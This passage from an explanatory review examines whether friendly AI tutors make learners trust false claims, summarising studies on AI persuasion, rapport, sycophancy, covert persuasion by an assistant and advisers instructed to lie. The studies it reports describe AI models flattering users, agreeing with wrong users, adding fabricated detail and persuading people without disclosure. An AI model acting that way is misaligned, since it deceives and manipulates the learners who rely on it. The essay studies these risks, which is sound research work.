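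Only the version without facts did clearly worse than the original. In the second experiment, some participants received a single message tailored to their belief instead of having a conversation, which left little room for rapport to develop. The message lowered their belief by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for a full conversation and 1.4 for a chat about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs.

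The researchers assigned people to versions at random, so these comparisons support conclusions about cause. Most of the effect required evidence and reasoning, but not a long text, an apparently neutral AI, a friendly framing or a back-and-forth exchange. However, the comparisons don't isolate the effect of facts. When the researchers removed facts, they also removed sources and logical argument, and the AI used stories and appeals to feeling instead.

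The conclusion about rapport is less direct, since no version was designed to add or remove it. After the experiment, the researchers had another language model, GPT-4o, rate the first message of each conversation for 16 strategies, such as finding common ground or citing experts. These ratings showed that two of the instructions had unintentionally reduced rapport, by 1.4 standard deviations in "just the facts" and 1.1 in the concise version, yet neither version was detectably less effective. In the version without facts, rapport was as high as in the original, but most of the effect disappeared. This is good evidence that rapport could not replace facts in these conversations.

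The researchers also used the ratings to examine which strategies went with larger changes of mind. One standard deviation more factual rebuttal went with a further fall in belief of about 4.9 points. The figure for rapport was −0.1, with a plausible range from −2.2 to 1.9. This analysis is correlational, because the researchers did not assign the amount of rapport in each message, and it depends on GPT-4o's judgement of what rapport looks like. It also leaves out the second and third messages, when an AI has had more opportunity to build rapport.

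A moderate effect of rapport could also have gone unnoticed because each comparison in the first experiment could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 6 or 7 points, more than half of the original effect. Costello and colleagues accept that individual features may contribute to a smaller degree. Across three experiments, they found that people who trusted AI more at the outset changed their minds more, by about 2 points for each step on a seven-point trust scale. If a warm manner raises trust in AI, it could therefore slightly increase how much people change their minds.

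### Many claims, true or false

Work on political persuasion also suggests that information is what persuades people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 19 language models could argue for political positions with almost 77,000 people in Britain. The researchers told the models to use one of eight strategies. Supplying facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Another strategy, deep canvassing, did worse than the plain instruction. It comes from doorstep campaigning and relies on respectful listening and personal stories.

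The number of factual claims in a conversation explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect among the versions the researchers tried. But more claims often meant less accuracy. When one version of GPT-4o used the facts-and-evidence strategy, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other strategies. The errors themselves did not seem to help persuade people. When the researchers told a model to invent information, it made slightly more false claims and was no more persuasive.

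*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested the explanation by limiting the AI to human speed and length. Normally its replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while elite human debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. Without the limits, the AI moved opinion 4.1 points more than coached debaters. The limits eliminated that lead and reduced the number of checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

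The slower AI seemed more human but persuaded people less, which counts against the idea that human likeness makes chatbots convincing. But people also felt less understood by the slower AI and enjoyed the conversation less. Those ratings fell by 6 or 7 points on a 100-point scale, about half as much as ratings of its arguments and of how much people had learned. Slowing the AI down therefore reduced warmth a little, and the experiment does not cleanly separate this from the other effects of slowing it down.

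The most worrying result for learners is that Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments found almost no relation between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and people's sense that it had "lied or made things up" (a correlation of 0.05). Inaccurate claims were also as closely associated as accurate ones with people feeling they had learned a lot. These are correlations, but they are what one would expect if people cannot check claims during a conversation and so respond to how many there are.

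In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI argue for or against it. In the first experiment, the AI raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. More than a quarter of the substantive claims it made for the theory were plainly false. Participants still thought the AI arguing for the theory was more collaborative and made stronger arguments than the AI arguing against it.

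Arguing for the truth had some advantages. Arguments against a conspiracy theory were more likely than arguments for it to change someone's mind by a very large amount. When the researchers told a model to use only accurate arguments, its effect when promoting conspiracy theories fell to 4.6 points, while its effect when debunking them stayed at 11.0. A similar instruction would help less with a tutor, whose false statements are usually mistakes. A tutor can't know to leave out a false claim about dark energy if it has no indication that the claim is false.

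### Do the findings conflict?

Yazan and colleagues found that warmth matters in an experiment that kept the facts the same and varied the tone. Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that it doesn't, but their experiment mostly varied the facts and the framing. The results seem to conflict, but they can both be right if people are persuaded mainly by information and a friendly tone adds a little when the decision is close. Judging by effect sizes and the number of people tested, the evidence for the influence of information is much stronger than the evidence for tone.

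The participants also differed in their initial beliefs. Believers in a conspiracy theory began with their belief at about 80 out of 100, and a friendly manner gave them no reason to change their minds. Most people in the trivia experiment had no firm opinion about which animal first recognised itself in a mirror. The physics student is more like them. She has no view on whether dark energy is weakening for the tutor to overcome, so even a small influence from its tone might be enough to persuade her. The research on conspiracy theories may therefore underestimate the effect of warmth in tutoring.

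It is also unclear whether persuasion depends on the number of claims or whether a few relevant ones are enough. In the conspiracy experiments, the concise version made about a third fewer claims than the original and was no less persuasive. Costello and colleagues suggest that persuasion depends on having the right evidence for the particular person. But in the political experiments, persuasion was clearly lower when the number of claims was cut by two thirds. That cut was larger, and the arguments did not have to answer a belief that the participant had just explained in detail.

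Under either explanation, a tutor could mislead the physics student without being especially kind to her. Suppose it tells her that dark energy is weakening and adds the name of a survey, the number of galaxies in it and a level of statistical significance. She can't check these details, but they make the claim sound well supported. A language model can produce such details whether or not they are correct. A curt tutor could add them as easily as a friendly one, so making tutors less warm would not solve the problem.

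An experiment could separate the effect of warmth from the effect of detail by having a warm or neutral tutor give learners false statements with either one or ten supporting details. None of the studies above did this, and all but one measured belief or trust after brief contact with an unfamiliar system. The exception, a survey in Abramson and colleagues' review, found that existing voice assistant users who saw their assistant as more human-like also rated its integrity more highly, but it did not establish which perception came first.

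## What changes over weeks of contact

The third premise of the worry about friendly tutors is that their influence grows as learner and tutor get to know each other. This requires rapport or trust to last, which did not always happen with older software. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes an earlier study in which 118 people had seven five-minute conversations with Mitsuku, an older chatbot, over three weeks. They grew less attracted to it, told it less about themselves, and did not see it as a friend at the end.

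Timothy Bickmore and Rosalind Picard had more success with an animated exercise adviser in a 2005 study. They asked 101 people to use an exercise program every day for a month. People liked and trusted the adviser more when it used social skills, such as small talk and empathy, than when it kept to the task, and the difference was still there after four weeks. This result concerns how people felt about the adviser and doesn't show whether they believed more of what it told them.

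### Four weeks with a relationship-seeking model

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on rapport with language models. The researchers recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk with a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the same model, Llama 3.1. The coldest version was formal and avoided any personal relationship. The warmest joked, expressed feelings, claimed to have had personal experiences and showed a personal interest in the user.

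The researchers made these versions by steering, which means adding a fixed set of numbers to the model's activations (the values it computes while processing text) to push its replies towards a chosen trait. A larger multiple of those numbers pushes harder, and a negative multiple pushes the other way.

The table compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones, averaged over the month. Participants gave all the ratings on scales from 0 to 100.

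| What participants rated | Warm minus cold (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | 7.40 | below 0.001 |
| How helpful it was | 0.22 | 0.83 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.04 | below 0.001 |
| Feeling connected and understood | 10.34 | below 0.001 |
| Reliance | 2.71 | 0.042 |
| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | 14.48 | below 0.001 |

In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, because people found the warm versions less engaging and the cold ones more engaging, at about the same rate. Ratings of helpfulness stayed level.

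This fits Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal's proposal that friendliness matters less as people get to know each other. There was less support for their idea that smooth coordination matters more over time. Half the participants had a model that remembered earlier conversations. They clearly noticed its memory, but it made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful they found the model. This is a partial test, since memory is only one part of coordination, but it suggests that a tutor may gain less than expected from recalling details such as "Tuesday's merry-go-round".

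Attachment grew in some ways as the appeal faded. Sadness at the end of each week's conversations rose by about 2 points a week, and faster with the warm versions. Most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose the model. Then 44% of them chose to spend unpaid time saying goodbye to it. But people felt less understood over the weeks, and this decline was also faster with the warm versions.

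Attachment, engagement and the sense of having a friend all peaked at the second-warmest level, perhaps because people found the warmest excessive. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 commercial and open models, and estimated that the typical model of 2025 was a little over halfway from the unsteered Llama to that peak. So a tutor built on an ordinary model may already be fairly close to the level that produces the most attachment, even if no one designed it to be.

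The shift towards seeing the AI as a friend was among the largest effects in the trial. It was present after the first week and held steady for the rest of the month. If the same is true of tutors, the physics student's view of hers had probably settled by her second week and changed little over the next six weeks.

The result for reliance is the most relevant to her and also one of the weakest. The measure averages agreement with two kinds of statement, that the person wished to discuss problems with the AI between sessions and that they had "used information that the AI told me or acted on its advice". Someone who had used only correct information would agree with the second as readily as someone who had been misled. What people talked about also mattered about three times as much as the model's manner. People who debated government policy, which is closer to a physics lesson, scored 8.6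 points lower on reliance than people who discussed their feelings and personal lives. This gap widened from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth.

The trial's outcomes did not include belief in specific claims. The researchers ran weekly persuasion tasks, on moral dilemmas and on giving part of a bonus to charity, but they are reporting those results separately. Participants may therefore have become fond of the model without believing more of what it told them. However, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) found that people who trusted a chatbot more were also more emotionally dependent on it at the end of the study. Since that study measured trust only at the end, it is unclear whether trust or dependence came first.

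Kirk and colleagues also tested the steered models for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or please the user at the cost of accuracy. The score rose from 37% at the coldest setting to 89% at the warmest, though these settings covered a slightly wider range than participants encountered. On most other tests, including tests of knowledge and reasoning, the versions used in the trial stayed within 2–5% of the unsteered model. Steering for warmth therefore made the model much more likely to agree with a user who was wrong, but had little effect on its performance on most other tests. A learner who tells such a tutor her misconception may be told that she is right, and she is then trusting a source that has become less reliable where she needs correcting.

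### Slow growth in trust

Trust can also grow when nobody has tried to make the AI more appealing. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed personal relationships with a language model for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The model had access to earlier sessions for some people, to their answers to a long questionnaire for others, and to neither for the rest. In all three groups, people felt closer to the model from day to day, rated it more competent and useful, and became more willing to take its advice. The daily increases were small, at 0.08 to 0.19 standard deviations.

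In the British trial, by contrast, ratings of helpfulness did not rise over the month. The two results are compatible if most of the change happens in the first few days, as it did for whether participants saw the AI as a friend. The topics and models also differed, so this explanation is a guess.

Akbulut and colleagues came closer than Kirk and colleagues to measuring overreliance. On the last day, the AI suggested unusual uses for a household item, some of them impossible, and participants decided which to accept. They believed that part of their bonus depended on choosing plausible ones. People whose model had information about them accepted about as many impossible suggestions as people whose model had none.

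Everyone did the task only once, after five days of contact, so it can't show whether the contact made people less careful. It is also a limited guide to tutoring, because it measures attention more than readiness to accept a claim one cannot check. Anyone who thinks for a moment can see that an impossible use for a household item won't work.

*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) is a dataset that could show a longer trend in trust, but the researchers did not report whether trust rose or fell. It contains 3,080 conversations between 770 Italian adults and four language models. Each person had one conversation a week for four weeks, always with the same model and on the same topic (climate change, anxiety about maths or health misinformation), and filled in a questionnaire on trust in language models before each conversation. The researchers confirmed that the questionnaire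 measured the same thing every week.

The data have limitations for studying rapport. Of 2,644 people who registered, only 814 completed all four conversations, and those who stayed may have been the ones who liked talking to an AI. The models had instructions to point out fallacies in people's arguments, which a friendly tutor does not usually do. Carrillo and colleagues also had to drop the trust-scale statement closest to the problem of overreliance, "Although I generally trust the results of LLMs, the final word is always mine", because it did not fit with the others. How comfortable people are with language models may not reliably predict whether they make the final judgment themselves.

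### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

If long contact lowers people's guard, a chatbot they have used for weeks should be able to influence them without their noticing. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this with 3,160 American voters. Participants first spent four weeks using a general assistant similar to ChatGPT, built for the study. Then, for eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever there was a natural opening in the conversation. The others used an unmodified assistant, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds about basic income.

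The researchers converted the results into a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved the vote by 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance, and one open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive scale of three questions, the effect was 0.034 standard deviations for the hidden persuasion and 0.36 for the open conversation.

Part of the reason is that the subject rarely came up. The assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the treated group's conversations, and 40% of the group never saw the message, even after the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Rarity doesn't explain everything, because even among people who did see the message, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose habits gave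 the assistant more openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those whose habits gave it the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. The hidden messages were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open one. This agrees with the experiments on conspiracy theories and politics, in which detailed evidence accounted for most of the persuasion.

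Trust changed only slightly. During the first four weeks, average trust in the assistant rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale, a larger rise than in trust in AI generally. Participants who then had eight weeks of hidden persuasion trusted the assistant about as much as the other groups did. Those who had trusted the assistant more at the outset moved slightly further than the rest (0.060 standard deviations against 0.021), but a gap that size could easily arise by chance. People in the hidden persuasion group were a little more likely to call the assistant biased and a little less willing to keep using it.

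After up to three months of using the assistant, some of these people still noticed a slant that its designers had tried to hide. These findings count against a strong version of the third premise, in which weeks of contact make people accept whatever a familiar chatbot tells them.

Familiarity may still make people somewhat easier to persuade, because the researchers did not vary the length of contact. Everyone had four weeks of practice first, so there was no group of newcomers to compare them with. The closest comparison is a separate experiment by Velez and colleagues, in which people recruited online had a single persuasive conversation about basic income with one of the two models behind the assistant. Their views shifted by 0.56 standard deviations with one model and 0.82 with the other, more than the long-term users' views did. The samples and settings differ too much for a firm comparison,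 but these results show no sign that familiarity made people easier to persuade.

The experiment is less reassuring about tutors than about general assistants. Someone who asks an assistant about recipes and holidays gives it few openings to argue for a view, whereas a physics tutor talks about physics in every session. Participants also already had a view for the assistant to argue against, but the student does not. She asked about dark energy herself, so the tutor will probably explain it fully rather than mention it in passing.

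### Errors and apologies

Longer contact also gives a learner more chances to catch mistakes. Vu and colleagues suggest that this could make students less willing to rely on an AI tutor over time, citing research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it err. Rapport might weaken this protection against misplaced trust if learners forgive a tutor they like.

An experiment in Shanghai provides some evidence on forgiveness, although it lasted only one session. In *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots*, Mou, Ye and Ma (2026) gave 132 students an investment game in which a chatbot called Tobi recommended digital artworks. A hidden person played Tobi from a script. Tobi was casual with half the students and called them "friend", and was deferential with the others and called them "master". In each of seven rounds, the students decided how many of 100 virtual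 coins to entrust to Tobi, then rated their trust from 0 to 10 after learning the outcome. The researchers arranged losses in the fourth and sixth rounds.

Students entrusted more coins to the friend than to the servant from the start, 76 versus 66 in the first round and 82 versus 69 in the second. Yet they rated their trust in the two about equally in both rounds, so a friendly manner can evidently change people's behavior without changing how much trust they report.

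After the first loss, rated trust fell by 1.5 points for the friend and 2.6 for the servant. This supports the idea that people forgive a friend more easily, but students in both groups cut their investments by similar amounts. Mou and colleagues conclude that friendliness also helped trust recover, but their own tests found no difference in recovery. Averaged over all the students, one successful round restored more than half of the rated trust lost in the first failure. Being called "master" may also have put some students off, in which case the results reflect their discomfort with the servant as much as the benefit of a friend.

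Tobi's losses were impossible to miss, but people can overlook a chatbot's errors in ordinary use, and those who notice them react differently. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) asked users how hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) had affected their trust. Of these users, 49% reported no change, 20% a minor fall and 31% a significant loss. Some in the last group had not known that hallucinations existed until the survey showed them one, so they had presumably been trusting answers without considering this risk. These results are self-reported, and users who had noticed no errors had no such experience to lower their trust.

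Chatbots usually apologise when a user points out a mistake, and this seems to help restore trust. In an analysis of students' ChatGPT logs, *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) found that apologies by the model were the strongest predictor of sustained use, while plainly wrong or contradictory answers predicted less sustained use. This is a correlation, and students who care enough to argue with a wrong answer may both receive more apologies and keep using the chatbot longer. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) measured changes in trust directly, using a construction robot that failed at two tasks. After the robot apologised and showed a sad face, people regained 44% of the trust they had lost in the first failure and 38% of the trust they had lost in the second.

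A language model can easily produce an apology, and apologizing doesn't make its next answer more accurate. A student who catches a sign error has good reason to trust the tutor a little less. If a gracious apology then fully restores her trust, she is ignoring the evidence of the error. The apology would be a reason to regain some trust if it came with a change that made the same error less likely, but she usually can't tell whether it did.

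### Students over a semester

No semester-long study appears to have measured whether learners accept more claims they cannot check as they get to know an AI tutor. The closest studies use students' own reports of trust or checking, and they cover general-purpose AI tools more than tutors.

*Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) followed computer science students who used the coding assistant Copilot, first in a lecture and then in a project on a large body of code. It found that their trust changed over both periods. The researchers recommend that students try such tools on tasks of varying difficulty, so that their trust comes to match what the tools can do, and that they stay able to test and debug code without them. A physics student has no equivalent of running code to check a tutor's claims about cosmology.

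*Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026) surveyed about 100 students at the beginning and end of a semester on how they checked whether an AI's answer was correct. The researchers sorted the replies into categories such as checking independently, comparing with an outside source, questioning the AI further and doing little or nothing. The survey is relevant to the physics student, whose subject is almost the same, but students may describe more checking than they do, and questioning the AI further adds no independent evidence. Over the semester, their average rating of AI's effect on their learning rose slightly, from 5.85 to 6.35 out of 10.

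Learners could also check less because they never learn how. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), 67 adults judged whether news items were real or fake in three sessions over four weeks. In each session, they judged some items alone, discussed them with an AI and then judged new items alone. The researchers had removed the items on which the AI was wrong, so participants were right to follow it, and doing so raised their accuracy by about 21 percentage points.

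The benefit did not carry over to new items. When people judged items alone right after the discussion, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the fourth week than in the first session, almost entirely because they missed more fakes. Accuracy at the start of each session, before any help, fell by 6.8 points, which could be chance. Fatigue or boredom may account for some of the decline, and the study had no comparison group that worked without AI. The AI also had instructions to persuade people of the right answer, while a good tutor would try to teach them how to find it. Still, a month of agreeing with a reliable source did not make these people better at judging for themselves, and two months of correct answers about mechanics may not help the student judge an answer about dark energy.

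## How trust forms when no one says whether the tutor was right

Feedback here means outside information about whether an answer was right. The physics student can get it on mechanics by comparing her tutor's answers with her textbook, but she has none on recent cosmology. The worry about friendly tutors assumes that learners seldom check what a tutor tells them, and that trust earned on checkable material carries over to the rest. Recent experiments have tested both assumptions, mostly with chatbots set up to give wrong answers.

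### Planted errors in a statistics course

For *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot for introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors. The 177 participants, college students and other adults, worked through practice problems on a site similar to an online course platform. They could ask the chatbot anything and also had an online textbook and a search engine. Every reply had a button for reporting a problem, and the researchers offered a small bonus for using it.

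Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025) reports that learners had, on average, about a 15% chance of successfully reporting an error. Those who encountered errors got 25 to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60 to 66% for those whose chatbot made none.

These learners had more reason to check than most students do at home, since they could infer from the button that something might be wrong and would earn a bonus for finding it. Some may have noticed an error without reporting it, but the low scores suggest this was uncommon. The study was quasi-experimental, without full random assignment, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but such differences are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 30 points.

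The undetected errors also lowered learners' self-efficacy, their belief that they could do the work. A student who misses the errors may blame herself for her confusion and rely more on the chatbot that caused it.

### Why novices do not check

Many learners saw no need to check the chatbot's answer unless it conflicted with what they already knew. This works well for an expert but badly for a beginner. A beginner who has never heard of a standard error knows nothing that would conflict with a wrong definition, and one who has learned a wrong definition will notice a conflict when the chatbot is right.

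Others assumed the chatbot knew better, especially when the topic was new to them. Its fluent, confident replies made it seem competent. Participants who trusted it less reported more of its errors. In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) add two more reasons from earlier research: learners are mentally overloaded, and they put short-term gains first. A student with nine problems left may not want to spend ten minutes checking an answer that looks fine.

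The errors affected some people more than others. People who had used chatbots less and those who were not native English speakers reported fewer errors. Scores fell further among women and among people who knew less statistics. Li suggests withholding chatbots until students have learned the basics, which would help with statistics but not with a subject in which the student never learns enough to judge the answers.

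Learners also get a misleading picture of how often a chatbot errs. The students in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* mostly mentioned invented citations and made-up facts, probably because these are easy to check rather than because they are the most common errors. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), which examined AI feedback on statistics exams, separates errors that students can easily spot from convincing but wrong explanations that they can hardly detect. If the physics student kept a list of her tutor's mistakes, it would include the nonexistent reference but omit the faulty explanation she had accepted, and it would be most incomplete on the subjects she knew least about.

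### An adviser that was always wrong

Li and colleagues measured whether people caught individual errors. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked whether people learn, over a series of conversations, that an adviser is unreliable. Their four experiments used the same basic procedure.

Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence. One question was whether the water level in a pool rises or falls when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the water. The questions were hard enough that participants averaged 49% correct, no better than guessing.

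Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an AI adviser, spending up to five minutes on each. In the first three experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for an assigned answer, lie if that helped and try to build rapport. Participants knew that the adviser might be wrong, but not that it had been told which side to take. After each conversation, they answered the question again.

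The adviser built a track record over the first four conversations by arguing for the right answer in all four, in two or in none. Whatever its record, it agreed with the participant's own answer in two of these conversations and disagreed in the other two. In the fifth conversation it always disagreed, and the table shows how many participants then switched to its answer.

| Experiment and participants | Final question | Feedback after each conversation | Adviser had always been right | Half right | Always wrong |
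|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | One they were unsure of | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | One they were unsure of | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (420 students) | The correct answer they were surest of | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 (same students) | The correct answer they were surest of | No | 38% | – | 48% |

The third experiment split its students further, and its percentages cover only the roughly half who had full conversations. When students got feedback, they relied much more on an adviser that had been right. Without feedback, they followed an adviser that had been wrong all four times about as readily as one that had been right every time, and the difference between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. The first two experiments took place at different times with different students, but the third assigned feedback at random and found the same pattern.

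Feedback did not fully protect people who were unsure of their own answers. In the first experiment, students who had just seen the adviser fail four times rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but 61% still took its advice.

Feedback can even make a good adviser's rare mistakes more harmful. In the third experiment, the adviser's last answer was always false, and participants had been 95% sure of the correct one. Two thirds of participants gave up the correct answer when feedback had confirmed four times that the adviser was right, compared with 38% of those who had an equally accurate adviser but no feedback. Giving it up was understandable, because the adviser had just corrected two other answers they had been confident in.

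### Doubting a claim without doubting the source

People without feedback still rejected some of the adviser's answers. When it disagreed with them in the first four conversations of the third experiment, they accepted its answer 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. Yet those who had rejected some of its false answers trusted it no less in the last conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. Similarly, the physics student might dismiss an odd remark about friction and still trust the tutor's next answer as much as before.

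Participants also resisted false answers better when they were sure of the right one. Across all four experiments, when participants had been 90% confident, an AI adviser was about 17 percentage points more persuasive arguing for the truth than for a falsehood. When they had been 50% confident, the difference was about one point. People who said they knew a lot about a subject were no harder to persuade than others, but those who liked thinking hard about problems were somewhat harder. A learner who is new to a topic is usually unsure, so true claims are unlikely to persuade her much more than false ones.

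Jones and colleagues also tested whether a track record matters without conversation. Some participants in the third experiment saw only a one-line hint that named the adviser's answer. Conversations persuaded more people than hints did (42% against 17%). But when participants received feedback, the record affected hints too: 25% followed a hint from a source that had always been right, and 6% followed one from a source that had always been wrong. In their main test, the researchers found no sign that the record mattered more in conversation, though a secondary measure, change in confidence, suggested that it might. People may have learned which source gave right answers without any growth in rapport.

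These results may not fully apply to tutors, for two reasons. The adviser was trying to persuade people, whereas a tutor usually errs by accident. Participants also had no money at stake, so they may have resisted less than a student whose grade depended on the answer. However, the bonus in the statistics course did not make learners good at finding errors, and a tutor explains wrong claims as confidently as correct ones.

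### Human advisers, first impressions and flattery

In the fourth experiment, 263 adults made the decisions, each advised by either another participant or GPT-5. Everyone received feedback. People ended up agreeing with the AI in 83% of conversations and with the human in 65%. In the last conversation, 90% followed an AI that had always been right, and 55% followed one that had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

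The human advisers were not teachers. They had found the questions as hard as everyone else did, and their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. Even when defending the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. So the experiment does not show that students would believe an AI over a physics lecturer. A human adviser who explains a right answer badly may get less credit for it, and AI tutors rarely have this problem.

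Trust in the AI was high from the start. In the first conversation, before it had any record, it persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it, while human advisers persuaded 50%. Jones and colleagues conclude that people begin with high trust in AI and lose it when they learn of errors. Their data also suggest that a good record increases trust. The AI's success rate rose from 74% to 90% in a comparison that corrected for early conversations having more true answers, which are easier to argue for. The researchers had not planned that comparison, and the result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.041).

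High initial trust makes the effect of long contact harder to judge. If the physics student was ready to believe her tutor on the first evening, two months of pleasant conversation could not raise her trust much further, though they might keep it from falling.

The researchers also had a language model label the strategies used in 3,563 conversations, and flattery was the one most strongly associated with success. When the adviser's first message flattered the participant, the odds that it would win the argument were about 2.5 times as high, after adjusting for how the participant had opened the conversation. This fits the small effect of warmth in the trivia experiment, where every warm answer began with a compliment. But the researchers didn't assign flattery at random, and a model may flatter people who already seem to be changing their minds. Appeals to authority were associated with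 failure when the researchers looked at each strategy separately.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Older research on machines describes two opposite mistakes, one of which is automation bias, the uncritical acceptance of a machine's output. It has two forms, and both could occur with a tutor. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not point it out, as when a student assumes her working is correct because the tutor raised no objection. In an error of commission, the person follows the machine's wrong advice.

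Qadir and Mumtaz (2026), in *The Psychology of Learning from Machines*, cite a well-known experiment in which people worked with an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. They missed 55% of the events that the aid failed to flag, and followed its advice nearly every time the advice was wrong. They did worse than people who had no aid.

In algorithm aversion, by contrast, people forgive a machine's mistake less readily than a person's. Qadir and Mumtaz link the two to expertise, saying that novices rely on AI too much and experts too little. One plausible reason is that experts see more of its errors.

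Recent evidence suggests that a few visible errors put people off language models less than the term "algorithm aversion" implies. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults an AI tool that drew ten diagrams and got one, three or five of them wrong. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. Average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. If participants had taken these error rates at face value and cared only about average winnings, the tool's value to them would have fallen by 20 cents, from 45 after one error to 25 after five, but bids fell by only 6. This comparison is rough, because participants had to write the tool's instructions and may also have doubted their own skill. Errors on easy diagrams did not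 lower bids significantly more than errors on hard ones.

Vu and colleagues found that the students who had both a supposedly human and a supposedly AI tutor were forgiving too. They thought less of a tutor after a mistake but usually explained the mistake away, especially if the tutor admitted and corrected it. Their reactions did not differ consistently between the two labels.

Learners develop aversion only after seeing the tutor make an error. When they can't see its errors, only automation bias remains, as in Jones and colleagues' experiments without feedback. The physics student may therefore trust the same tutor slightly too little on mechanics, where she remembers last week's sign error, and far too much on cosmology, where it may have made several errors she never noticed.

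More feedback does not always improve judgement. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) found that telling people how things had turned out made them trust an AI more on average. But it also made some people trust the AI too much and others too little, and their decisions with it got worse. People can read too much into feedback on a handful of answers, in either direction.

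### Agreement in place of feedback

People who get no feedback can still check whether an adviser agrees with them. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, studied this by briefly showing people two boxes of dots and asking which held more. Participants stated their confidence, heard a recorded adviser's opinion and could then change their answer. Half of them heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong.

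In one experiment with 46 participants, the researchers varied advisers' accuracy and agreement separately. Two of the four advisers were right about 80% of the time and two about 60%. Within each pair, one agreed with the participant about 80% of the time and the other about 60%. People who received feedback gave higher trust ratings to the accurate advisers and, to a lesser degree, to the agreeable ones. For people without feedback, only agreement affected the ratings. Accuracy still had a small effect on how far they changed their answers, so they may have sensed more than they reported.

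Agreement is not a bad guide in every case. In another of the experiments, the advisers' errors were unrelated to the participants' own, and people could tell better advisers from worse ones even without feedback. The reason is simple arithmetic. On a question with two options, suppose that the learner is right with probability *a* and the adviser with probability *b*, independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

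chance of agreement = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

A learner who is right 70% of the time will agree with an 80% accurate adviser on 62% of questions and with a 60% accurate one on 54%. Over many questions, she could notice the difference. But if she is only guessing and is right half the time, she will agree with any adviser on about 50% of questions, so she cannot use agreement to judge the adviser's accuracy.

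This helps to explain why participants in Jones and colleagues' study learned so little without feedback. On average they were guessing, and the researchers had set the adviser to agree with them in two out of four conversations. People who know something about a subject and form their own view first might do better.

Learners with a tutor often do neither. The physics student read the tutor's explanation of dark energy, found that it made sense, and adopted the tutor's view. If she now judges the tutor's reliability on cosmology by how often it agrees with her, it will seem almost always right, because her views came from the tutor.

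### From homework to dark energy

A calculation with invented numbers shows how these habits could add up. Suppose the student has checked 20 of the tutor's homework answers and found 19 right, but the tutor is right only 60% of the time about unsettled science, meaning results too new or disputed for textbooks to settle.

Bayesian reasoning is a method for revising a belief in proportion to the evidence. A standard version for counting right and wrong answers begins with a uniform prior, which treats every possible accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely. This has the same effect as starting with one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong one:

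expected accuracy = (right answers + 1) / (all answers + 2)

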